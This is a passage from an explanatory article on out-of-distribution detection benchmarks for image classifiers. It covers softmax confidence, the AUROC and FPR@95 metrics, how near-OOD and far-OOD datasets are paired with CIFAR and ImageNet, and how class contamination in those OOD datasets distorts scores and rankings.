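# Near-OOD and far-OOD: how out-of-distribution detection benchmarks pair datasets with different classes

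## What does an out-of-distribution detection benchmark measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that a machine-learning model's training data did not cover. In image classification, this usually means detecting images whose true class is not one of the classifier's classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and gives two reasons for the task. Users of a food classifier will upload selfies, and the classifier should decline to name a dish. A self-driving car will meet objects missing from its training images, and it should then warn the driver and hand over control.

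Suppose a classifier has the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and someone shows it a photograph of an apple. It will name one of its ten classes, because its output has no place for any other answer. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z₁ to z₁₀ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

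The probabilities always sum to one, so any probability that "ship" loses goes to the other nine classes. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) traces this to softmax's closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the known classes. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same ones. An image with weak evidence for every class can therefore get the same probabilities as an image with strong evidence for one.

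A classifier can assign a high probability to an input that belongs to none of its classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

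### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

Most benchmarks define OOD data by labels. In the version that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, give for their widely used benchmark suite, a classification problem comes with a fixed set of labels, Y_ID, and these are the in-distribution (ID) labels. The OOD labels are all the others:

Y_OOD = { y : y ∉ Y_ID }

The benchmark uses two sets of classes that do not overlap. An image is in-distribution (ID) if its true label is in the first set and out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true label is in the second. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, "airplane", "bird" and "truck" are ID classes, while "apple" and "mountain" are OOD classes. What the image looks like does not affect whether it counts as ID or OOD.

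Appearance does come into a wider usage. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts every input outside the ID inputs as OOD, and then sorts these inputs by what has changed. Two kinds of change matter for the benchmarks:

- Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows. The apple given to the CIFAR-10 classifier is an example, since no training image had that class.
- Covariate shift is a change in how the image looks while its class may stay the same. Zhang and colleagues' example is a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier with a dog class should still label "dog".

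Let x be an image and y its label. Covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of images, but not p(y|x), the distribution of labels given an image. Semantic shift is harder to isolate. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) held fixed. This is an idealisation because, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues point out, a shift in the labels also shifts the images. Many dataset pairs contain a good deal of both kinds of shift. For example, Wang and colleagues cite the practice of testing a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, against Places, a collection of scenes. The two datasets differ in both their classes and the general look of their pictures. A detector could use either difference to separate them, and we could not tell from its score which one it used.

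Whether a detector ought to reject the blurry dog is partly a question of use. Yang, Zhou and colleagues mention medical imaging as a field where a model may have to be so conservative that it refuses anything unlike its training data, even when the class is familiar. They nonetheless describe semantic shift as the mainstream target, and the label-set definition follows from that choice. (Full-spectrum detection, a stricter test, mixes covariate-shifted images into the ID data and requires the detector to accept them.)

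Zhang and colleagues also propose a definition that doesn't depend on classes, because they found none in earlier work. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if almost all of its probability mass lies in regions where the other has almost none. This definition also applies to tasks such as predicting a person's age from a photograph. For image classifiers, the label sets are what determine OOD status in practice.

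### From a score to a decision

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input and compares it with a threshold τ. In the form that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, use, a high score means that the input looks familiar:

- if S(x) ≥ τ, accept x as ID and keep the classifier's answer;
- if S(x) < τ, reject x as OOD.

Zhang and colleagues write the rule with the sign reversed, so that a high score means OOD. Nothing in the decision depends on this.

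The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ. In the three-class example above, MSP is 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would reject the input. MSP is a post-hoc detector, which means anyone with a trained classifier can apply it without retraining or extra data.

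A detector can use MSP even though MSP reaches 91% for noise, because familiar images only need to score higher than unfamiliar ones, and they usually do. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of scenes, the average MSP was 72%. This was far too high to be an accurate measure of confidence, but MSP still separated the scenes from CIFAR-10 images well.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, offer an explanation for why the maximum softmax probability (MSP) tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. The last hidden layer of a trained network holds features that distinguish the training classes from one another. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of those features, or to contain them in odd combinations, so the activations in that layer are small or point in an unusual direction. Small activations shrink all the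 logits towards zero, which flattens the probabilities and lowers the maximum. An unusual direction also tends to lower the maximum, because training typically produces evenly spread class weights. The explanation also indicates that MSP fails when an OOD image's activations overlap with those of training images. In their diagnostic experiments, this overlap was a larger problem than confident extrapolation into empty regions, the commonly suspected cause.

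MSP can also cause a detector to reject familiar inputs. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a photograph containing both animals. The network may detect both well, but softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so each class gets 0.5. That is the lowest MSP possible with two classes, so a detector would reject the photograph even though both animals are familiar.

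### AUROC and FPR@95

Raising the threshold rejects more OOD images but also more ID images. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a more ID-like score than a randomly chosen OOD input.

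Suppose three ID images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD images have confidences of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. These make nine pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. A tie would count as half. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that it therefore hides how hard it may be to choose a threshold. An AUROC of 100% guarantees that at least one threshold separates the two datasets, but the range of thresholds that do so may be very narrow, and whoever deploys the detector has to find it without having seen the OOD data.

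For that reason, most papers also report a figure for a single threshold. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs: ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly perturbs the image, and SNGP, which replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

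| Detector | AUROC | House numbers accepted when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 89.90% | 50.92% |
| SNGP | 99.06% | 4.95% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates an AUROC between 80% and 90% as "good". ODIN's AUROC is at the very top of that range, yet it fails to detect half of the house-number images.

The name FPR@95 is also ambiguous, because "positive" can refer to either ID or OOD inputs. The definition above takes ID as the positive class, as do Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark suite. Zhang and colleagues, in version 1.5, take OOD as positive. The threshold is then set to detect 95% of the OOD inputs, and the false positive rate is the share of ID inputs rejected by mistake.

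AUROC does not change when ID and OOD swap roles as the positive class, because the same pairs are in the right order either way. FPR@95 generally does change. Suppose one OOD confidence in the six-image example rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so that the OOD scores are 0.7, 0.65 and 0.3. With only three images in each class, reaching a 95% true positive rate requires detecting all three positives. If ID is positive, the threshold has to drop to 0.6 to accept every ID image, which also accepts two of the three OOD images, for an FPR of 67%. If OOD is positive, the threshold has to rise above 0.7 to flag every OOD image, which also flags one of the three ID images, for an FPR of 33%. The AUROC is 7/9 in both cases.

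The choice of positive class also affects which data determine the threshold. If ID is positive, the threshold depends only on the ID data, so a user could set the same threshold before deployment. If OOD is positive, the threshold changes with each OOD dataset, which no user has in advance. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without noting the change. The field has not settled on one since, and ID is positive again in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Readers therefore have to check each paper's definition before comparing FPR@95 values.

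### Why a benchmark needs a stand-in

All these measures require a set of OOD images, but the label-set definition gives little help in choosing one, because any dataset with a disjoint set of labels qualifies. The ID side of a benchmark is a finite dataset with a specific list of classes, split into training and test images, and the OOD side is everything else. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) note that the set of possible OOD inputs is infinite, so an evaluation has to use some proxy dataset. They call the customary choices relatively arbitrary and see no guarantee that results on them carry over to the inputs a deployed system will meet.

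Researchers usually train a classifier on one ID dataset, then score that dataset's held-out test images together with images from another dataset that shares no classes with it. The two datasets form a dataset pair, and each pair yields its own AUROC. Researchers normally repeat the test with several OOD datasets. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), for instance, pairs ImageNet with several OOD datasets and tests 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one network architecture.

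How much the stand-in matters is visible in Hendrycks and Gimpel's original results. They trained one classifier on the handwritten digits of MNIST and applied one score, MSP, against five kinds of OOD input:

| OOD input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 99% |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white | 95% |
| Gaussian random noise | 90% |
| Typeface characters (notMNIST) | 85% |

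Every row uses the same classifier and the same score. Even so, the results for two kinds of random noise, neither of which looks like a digit to a person, differ by nine points. Pooling all five datasets gives 91%, but that figure also depends on which datasets are pooled. An AUROC therefore describes a detector on a particular pair of datasets, and a claim that a detector "achieves 95%" is incomplete without the names of both.

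Changing the dataset that stands in for OOD data may affect models' scores more than how the models compare with each other. Mukhoti and colleagues used a generative network to produce OOD images from the ID data. Models that did well on conventional dataset pairs also did well on the generated images, but the scores were consistently lower.

One dataset cannot represent every unfamiliar input, so benchmark designers use several OOD datasets and group them by how closely they resemble the ID data, though they disagree about how to define resemblance. When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, the standard example of near-OOD is CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of other objects and animals, and a standard example of far-OOD is SVHN, which contains images of house numbers.

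## Which datasets are paired, and how were they chosen?

Most OOD datasets were created for other purposes, such as training scene classifiers or describing surface textures. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces this reuse to the paper in which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP. Earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. Public research datasets made evaluation easier because anyone can download them and compare their class lists with the ID classes.

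### Partners for CIFAR

Besides their digit classifier, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD inputs were random Gaussian noise and SUN (Scene UNderstanding), a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, MSP reached an AUROC of 95% on SUN and 97% on noise. With CIFAR-100 it reached 91% on SUN and 88% on noise, so SUN was harder to detect than noise with CIFAR-10 but easier with CIFAR-100.

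CIFAR images measure only 32 × 32 pixels, so larger photographs have to be cropped or shrunk before they can serve as OOD data. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) did both in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ODIN. They used the 10,000 test images of Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the 10,000 test images of LSUN, which cover ten kinds of scene. For each dataset, they made a "crop" version by taking a random 32 × 32 patch from every image and a "resize" version by shrinking the whole image. They also shrank the 8,925 images of iSUN, a subset of SUN, and used two kinds of random noise as OOD data.

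Cropping and resizing the same photographs produces quite different tests. Liang and colleagues found that, with a network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN had an FPR@95 of 17.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet images but 44.3% on resized ones. They think this is probably because a crop shows only local detail, while a resized photograph keeps its overall layout, as CIFAR photographs do. To interpret a result labeled "Tiny ImageNet", readers therefore need to know how the researchers processed the images.

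Neither paper lists SVHN as an OOD dataset for CIFAR, although it is now regularly paired with it. SVHN is convenient because its cropped digits are already 32 × 32 colour images, so they need no further processing, and because CIFAR has no digit classes.

### Partners for ImageNet

Detection results on small images with few classes may not hold for larger problems. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, tested this by training the same type of network on 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes. The FPR@95 of MSP rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with all 1,000. They argue that an input can be OOD in more ways as the number of classes grows, and that results from CIFAR should not be expected to transfer.

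They therefore assembled four OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. For three of them they picked out classes by hand that they judged to be absent from ImageNet-1K, then sampled 10,000 images at random from those classes. (Later work found ID objects in some of these images all the same.)

| OOD dataset | What the full dataset contains | What Huang and Li took from it | AUROC of MSP |
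|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 859,000 photographs of over 5,000 plant and animal species | 10,000 images from 110 plant classes | 87.6% |
| SUN | 130,519 photographs of 397 kinds of scene | 10,000 images from 50 nature-related classes, such as forest and iceberg | 78.3% |
| Places | Photographs of 365 kinds of scene | 10,000 images from 50 classes | 76.8% |
| Textures | 5,640 images of textural patterns | All of it | 74.5% |

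These datasets have the advantage of high resolution. Huang and Li processed every image at 480 × 480 pixels, and CIFAR-sized photographs would have had to be enlarged 15 times in width and height to match. Two of the four datasets, Textures and Places, had been used before. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier tests of ImageNet detectors on both, along with synthetic blobs. Huang and Li added a fixed selection of images that others could reuse, and by the following year *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) described the four datasets as the settings of existing research.

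Two of the four datasets, SUN and Places, cover similar scenes, so scenes make up half of any average over the four. The iNaturalist sample contains only plants. Most of ImageNet's classes are animals or manufactured objects, but none of the four datasets consists mainly of unfamiliar examples of either. A detector could therefore do well on all four and still accept an unfamiliar breed of dog or type of tool.

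### Splitting one dataset instead

Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field with the same goal of classifying familiar inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones. Its researchers usually take one dataset and divide its classes. For instance, they train a classifier on six CIFAR-10 classes, the "known" classes, and use the other four as "unknown" classes at test time. Yang and colleagues, in the first version of OpenOOD, list three other common splits:

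- six MNIST digits against the other four;
- 50 CIFAR-100 classes against the other 50;
- 20 Tiny ImageNet classes against the other 180.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already used this design for text. They trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and treated the remaining five as OOD. MSP reached an AUROC of only 75% on this split, but 92% and 95% on two similar splits of Reuters news stories, so holding out classes does not always produce a hard test.

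The main advantage of a split is that the same people collected the images in both parts, in the same way and at the same size, so there is very little covariate shift for a detector to exploit. Liang and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They randomly divided CIFAR-100 into 80 ID classes and 20 OOD classes, trained a network on the 80, and compared MSP with ODIN on the held-out classes and on their other OOD datasets. The figures below are FPR@95 values.

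| OOD images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| LSUN, resized | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| iSUN, resized | 86.1% | 50.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| LSUN, cropped | 67.1% | 20.9% |

MSP did about as badly on the resized photographs as on the held-out classes. ODIN cut the error on the resized photographs by more than a third, but improved on MSP by only three percentage points on the held-out classes. Anyone who tested ODIN only on the other datasets would have seen a large improvement and missed that it barely extended to new classes from the same source.

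Splitting a dataset leaves few classes on each side. A six-class classifier is much simpler than most deployed ones, and four unknown classes are a small sample of what it might be given in use. The result may also depend on which four classes researchers hold out. CIFAR-10 allows 210 different six-four splits, and researchers usually average over five. They also can't use standard CIFAR-10 models, because those are trained on all ten classes, including the "unknown" ones. According to Yang and colleagues, the main practical difference between the two fields is that OOD benchmarks keep the training dataset whole and bring in other datasets.

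Pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 lets a researcher train on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and test on 100 others from the same source. Both datasets are subsets of an older collection called Tiny Images, so Zhang and colleagues expect very little covariate shift between them. Every near-OOD group in OpenOOD v1.5 likewise includes a dataset that shares its source with the ID data.

### Two harder partners for ImageNet

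The full ImageNet collection is also a natural source of images similar to those in ImageNet-1K. It has more than 20,000 classes, including the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, and is called ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K. Two OOD datasets draw on the remaining classes, but their creators selected the images very differently.

SSB-hard is the harder part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2022. They selected whole categories, favouring those close in meaning to the ImageNet-1K classes, and did not use any detector's scores. The version in OpenOOD v1.5 has 49,000 images from 980 categories.

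ImageNet-O does depend on a detector. Hendrycks and colleagues objected to the use of other research datasets as stand-ins for anomalies, because these datasets differ from ImageNet in many ways at once, and local image statistics alone are enough to give some of them away. They wanted images with unfamiliar content that otherwise looked like ImageNet photographs. Their figure pairs a triceratops, which is an ImageNet-1K class, with a visually similar *T. rex*, which is not. They built the dataset in four steps:

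1. They took the full ImageNet collection and deleted the ImageNet-1K classes.
2. They ran the remaining images through a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet-1K.
3. They kept the images to which the network assigned an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence.
4. They selected 2,000 visually clear images from these by hand.

They also limited the ID side to 200 of the 1,000 classes, chosen to cover most of ImageNet's broad categories. Some later papers drop this restriction. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, for example, uses ImageNet-1K as its ID dataset and adds ImageNet-O as a much harder test than the four datasets from *MOS*.

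High confidence from a ResNet-50 means a high MSP, so the third step keeps exactly the images on which one particular detector fails. This makes ImageNet-O unsuitable for comparing that detector with others. Suppose detectors A and B each wrongly accept 10 of 100 unfamiliar images, and four of those images fool both. The two detectors perform equally well on the full 100 images. On a dataset of only the 10 images that fooled A, however, A fails on all of them and B on four. B looks far better only because the dataset omits the six images that fooled B alone. Zhang and colleagues leave ImageNet-O out of OpenOOD v1.5 for this reason, citing earlier work by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv.

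Hendrycks and colleagues had some evidence that the problem is limited. Their images also fooled networks that played no part in the selection, and a DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture, performed near chance. In the example above, this would mean that A and B share many more than four errors. But Hendrycks and colleagues scored these other networks with MSP too, so their results show that the images are hard for MSP on many networks but don't establish how fair the dataset is to a detector with a different scoring rule.

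Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection to a benchmark that Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv proposed in 2023. The benchmark sorts ImageNet-21K images into levels of difficulty using the tested detector's own scores, so two detectors' results at the same level come from different images.

### The OpenOOD suite

OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the partners for four ID datasets:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD datasets | Far-OOD datasets |
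|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K for researchers with less computing power. Because it is paired with the same OOD datasets as ImageNet-1K, it also lets them see how a detector performs as the number of ID classes grows. NINCO contains 5,879 images that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked by hand for ID objects. OpenImage-O is drawn from Open Images, a large public collection of photographs.

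The suite drops several test sets used in the older pairs, including random noise. Its ImageNet tests no longer use SUN or Places, or the MNIST and SVHN datasets that the first version of OpenOOD paired with ImageNet. The suite also excludes Liang and colleagues' resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because obvious resizing artefacts make those images trivial to detect. Tiny ImageNet itself remains a near-OOD dataset for CIFAR, so results reported on "Tiny ImageNet" may come from either the excluded version or the accepted one.

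Zhang and colleagues also reserve some OOD images for tuning. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and several earlier papers chose them using images from the same OOD datasets they then tested on, a sample that a deployed detector does not have. Liang and colleagues, for example, held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune ODIN, though they report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. For the two CIFAR benchmarks, OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not occur in the test data, and for the two ImageNet benchmarks it sets aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O.

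### What papers use in practice

The suite was a response to inconsistency in the literature. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the ID and OOD datasets used in more than 100 recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition, all from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They found no consistent choice of pairs, and they marked the data in several papers as unrealistic or problematic. The open-set papers were more consistent, but they relied on small splits. The inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD appeared in 2022.

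This freedom makes it easy to present a method favourably. Yang and colleagues complain that some papers report results only on datasets where their method does well. They add that scores on some benchmarks already exceed 99%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

The older datasets are still in use. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a detector that uses the maximum and spread of a network's activations as well as their average. It follows OpenOOD but adds datasets from earlier influential papers. Its far-OOD group for CIFAR still includes cropped LSUN, resized LSUN and iSUN, and leaves out MNIST. For ImageNet, it uses all four datasets from *MOS* plus OpenImage-O as far-OOD, and adds ImageNet-O to the near-OOD group. These changes mean its averages are not comparable with OpenOOD's, though one paper can't show how common this is.

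The difference can be large. Hassan and colleagues publish separate results for each of their five far-OOD datasets for ImageNet, so anyone can recompute the average for other selections. The table gives average FPR@95 values for three detectors, all on Swin-B networks. ReAct limits unusually large activations, and ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features differ from those of the training images.

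| Detector | The four *MOS* datasets | All five datasets | The three that OpenOOD v1.5 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS with a nearest-neighbour score | 39.8% | 37.2% | 20.1% |
| ReAct | 60.1% | 59.4% | 54.6% |
| ViM | 63.0% | 59.7% | 51.9% |

The same DAVIS detector accepts about 40% of OOD images on one selection of datasets and about 20% on another. Almost all of the difference comes from SUN and Places, where it accepts 59% and 66%. The other two detectors also change order, with ReAct three points ahead of ViM on the *MOS* datasets and almost three behind on OpenOOD's. Hassan and colleagues took the ViM results from another paper and ran ReAct themselves, so part of the gap between the two may come from differences in set-up. Such differences would not explain why ViM's average falls by 11 points from the first column to the last while ReAct's falls by less than six.

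## Do the paired datasets really share no classes?

In the DAVIS results, the detector accepted 66% of the Places images, a higher share than for any other dataset in the comparison. Some of those acceptances may have been correct. If a Places photograph shows something that ImageNet-1K has a class for, the detector should accept it, but the benchmark counts this as an error. The presence of such images in an OOD dataset is called contamination.

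### How classes overlap

Comparing two datasets' lists of class names can miss an overlap for several reasons:

- Two names may mean the same thing. Textures has a category called "honeycombed", and ImageNet-1K has a class called "honeycomb".
- One class may contain the other. A rainbow lorikeet is a kind of lorikeet, so images from the ImageNet-21K class "rainbow lorikeet" also fit the ImageNet-1K class "lorikeet". The broader class can be on the OOD side too, as with "police dog", which mostly shows German shepherds, an ImageNet-1K class.
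- An image from an OOD class may also show an ID object. Some photographs of table knives include plates, and many images in the Textures category "striped" show zebras.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's *In or Out?* distinguishes categorical contamination, where the classes themselves overlap, from incidental contamination, where stray ID objects appear in images from other classes. Deleting the overlapping classes removes only the first kind, and someone has to inspect the images to remove the second.

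Some cases are hard to decide from class names alone. CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class, and CIFAR-100 has a "pickup truck" class. In everyday English a pickup is a truck, which would make the pickup images ID. But if CIFAR-10's class contains only heavy trucks, pickups are a new class. Either way, the effect on an overall score is small because this is only one of CIFAR-100's hundred classes.

ImageNet is especially prone to categorical overlap because its classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. No ImageNet-1K class sits above another in the tree, but the full ImageNet collection has classes at many levels, so a class outside ImageNet-1K can sit above or below one inside it. Comparing positions in the tree would still miss some overlaps, such as the one between "police dog" and "German shepherd", because "police dog" is neither above nor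 below any other dog class.

### The audit of ImageNet's OOD datasets

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured contamination in the datasets commonly paired with ImageNet-1K. They drew 400 images at random from each and looked for objects from any of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, including objects in the background. They left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. Samples this size have a sampling error of at most about five percentage points either way.

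| OOD dataset | Content | Images showing an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | Photographs of 1,316 species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far in meaning from ImageNet-1K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close in meaning to ImageNet-1K | 41.6% |
| COOD | The benchmark by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
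| 360OpenSetClasses | 360 classes from an earlier ImageNet challenge | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping categories | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs from Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Places has the highest rate, even though Huang and Li chose its categories by hand. These include hayfields, cornfields and lagoons, while ImageNet-1K has classes for hay, corn, seashores and lakeshores. Most images in the "underwater" category show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are also ID classes. The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely coincides with ImageNet-1K's "mushroom" class. Huang and Li's iNaturalist selection, by contrast, has almost no overlap with the ID classes. The audit does not cover SUN, their other scene dataset,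 which may have similar problems to Places.

Removing classes from Textures did little to reduce its overlap with ImageNet-1K. An earlier team had already deleted "honeycombed" and three other categories whose names match ImageNet-1K classes, but a fifth of the remaining images still showed in-distribution objects.

These rates depend on a strict definition of OOD. A photograph labeled "sky" is OOD by its label, because ImageNet-1K has no sky class, but Bitterwolf and colleagues count it as ID if an airliner appears anywhere in it. One could object that a tiny airliner in the background doesn't make it a picture of an aircraft, and a looser definition would lower the rates. The case for the strict definition is that a model that finds the airliner and names it correctly has not made a mistake. Bitterwolf and colleagues add that a contaminated dataset will penalize future models for finding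 objects that current models overlook.

### What contamination does to a score

Suppose a share c of the images labelled OOD really show ID classes, and a detector gives these images the same distribution of scores as ID test images. We can then calculate how far the detector's measured performance is from its true performance.

AUROC compares a random ID image with a random image labelled OOD. With probability 1 − c, the second image is truly OOD, and the ID image gets the higher score with probability A, the true AUROC. With probability c, the second image is contaminated. Both scores then come from the same distribution, so the ID image comes out ahead half the time. Therefore:

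measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c/2

For FPR@95, take ID as the positive class. The threshold accepts 95% of ID images and so accepts 95% of contaminated images too. If F is the share of truly OOD images that the detector accepts:

measured FPR@95 = (1 − c) × F + 0.95c

At a contamination rate of c = 0.2, a true AUROC of 95% becomes 86%, and a true FPR@95 of 10% becomes 27%. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 90% and an FPR@95 of 19%. At the 59.5% contamination rate of Places, these would be 70% and 57%.

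The second formula converts the DAVIS result, a measured FPR@95 of 66% on Places, to a true value of about 23%. This is close to the detector's 20% average on OpenOOD v1.5's three far-OOD datasets, so contamination may account for most of its apparent weakness on Places.

Contamination raises FPR@95 far more when OOD is the positive class, because the detector must then flag 95% of the images labelled OOD. With c = 0.2, a perfect detector first flags the 80% that are truly OOD, then needs another 15% to reach its target. These all come from the contaminated 20%, so it flags three quarters of the contaminated images. ID test images have the same distribution of scores, so it flags three quarters of them too. Its FPR@95 is therefore 75%, even though it separates ID from OOD perfectly.

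The formulas assume that contaminated images score like ID test images. This assumption fails when, for example, the ID object is small or partly hidden. A detector may then give the image a low score, and contamination lowers its measured performance less than the formulas imply.

Published results suggest this happens. If the formula held exactly, the audit's rates would limit average AUROC on OpenOOD's far-OOD group for ImageNet to 94.5%, or 95.4% with Textures43 in place of Textures. Zhang and colleagues report 95.7% for ASH, a post-hoc detector that removes a large part of a late layer's activations. The excess is small enough to be sampling error in the audit, but even to reach the limit, ASH would have to be perfect on every clean image. It probably rejects some of the contaminated images instead.

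### Whether contamination changes rankings

Under the formulas, contamination shrinks the gap between two detectors on a dataset to 1 − c of its true size but can't change their order. The order can change on a single dataset only if the detectors treat contaminated images differently. It can also change in an average over several datasets, because a heavily contaminated dataset has less influence on the average.

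A better model may be penalized for recognizing an ImageNet-1K object in an image labeled out-of-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. ImageNet-1K has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. A vision transformer (ViT), which is more accurate than ResNet-50, recognized the oranges with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image. ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that MSP rejected the image. The benchmark counts the ViT's result as an error and ResNet-50's as a success.

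Enough cases like this can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 20% of the images in an OOD dataset show in-distribution classes. Detector A accepts 95% of these images and 20% of the truly OOD ones, so its measured FPR@95 is 35%. Detector B accepts 50% and 25%, so its measured FPR@95 is 30%. B scores better, although A makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of image.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of cleaning by removing the contaminated images from their 400-image samples and retesting two detectors, MSP and Mahalanobis distance, on a ViT. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, taking into account how the features vary.

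| Dataset | Fall in FPR@95, MSP | Fall in FPR@95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 25.6 points | 33.2 points |
| Places | 19.6 points | 26.3 points |

Both detectors were much better than their scores on the original datasets suggested, and the score for Mahalanobis distance improved more after cleaning. We would expect this from the formula, because cleaning lowers FPR@95 by c × (95% − F), which is larger for a detector with a lower true FPR. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were images that contained ID objects.

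Bitterwolf and colleagues found changes in ranking through a different comparison, between results on the older, contaminated datasets and results on NINCO, their hand-checked replacement. On one ViT, the best method changed from ViM to Mahalanobis distance. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which also compares the image with the training set as a whole, rose from sixth to second.

The ranking of networks changed too. With MSP as the detector, ViTs pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, did best on the older datasets. On NINCO, a ConvNeXt-B did slightly better, with an average FPR@95 of 47.2% compared with 48.8% for the best CLIP-pretrained ViT.

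NINCO also has different classes from the older datasets, so contamination may not be the only cause of these changes. Results varied across the cleaned samples of the older datasets, but led to broadly the same conclusions about methods and models as results on NINCO did.

### How NINCO was built

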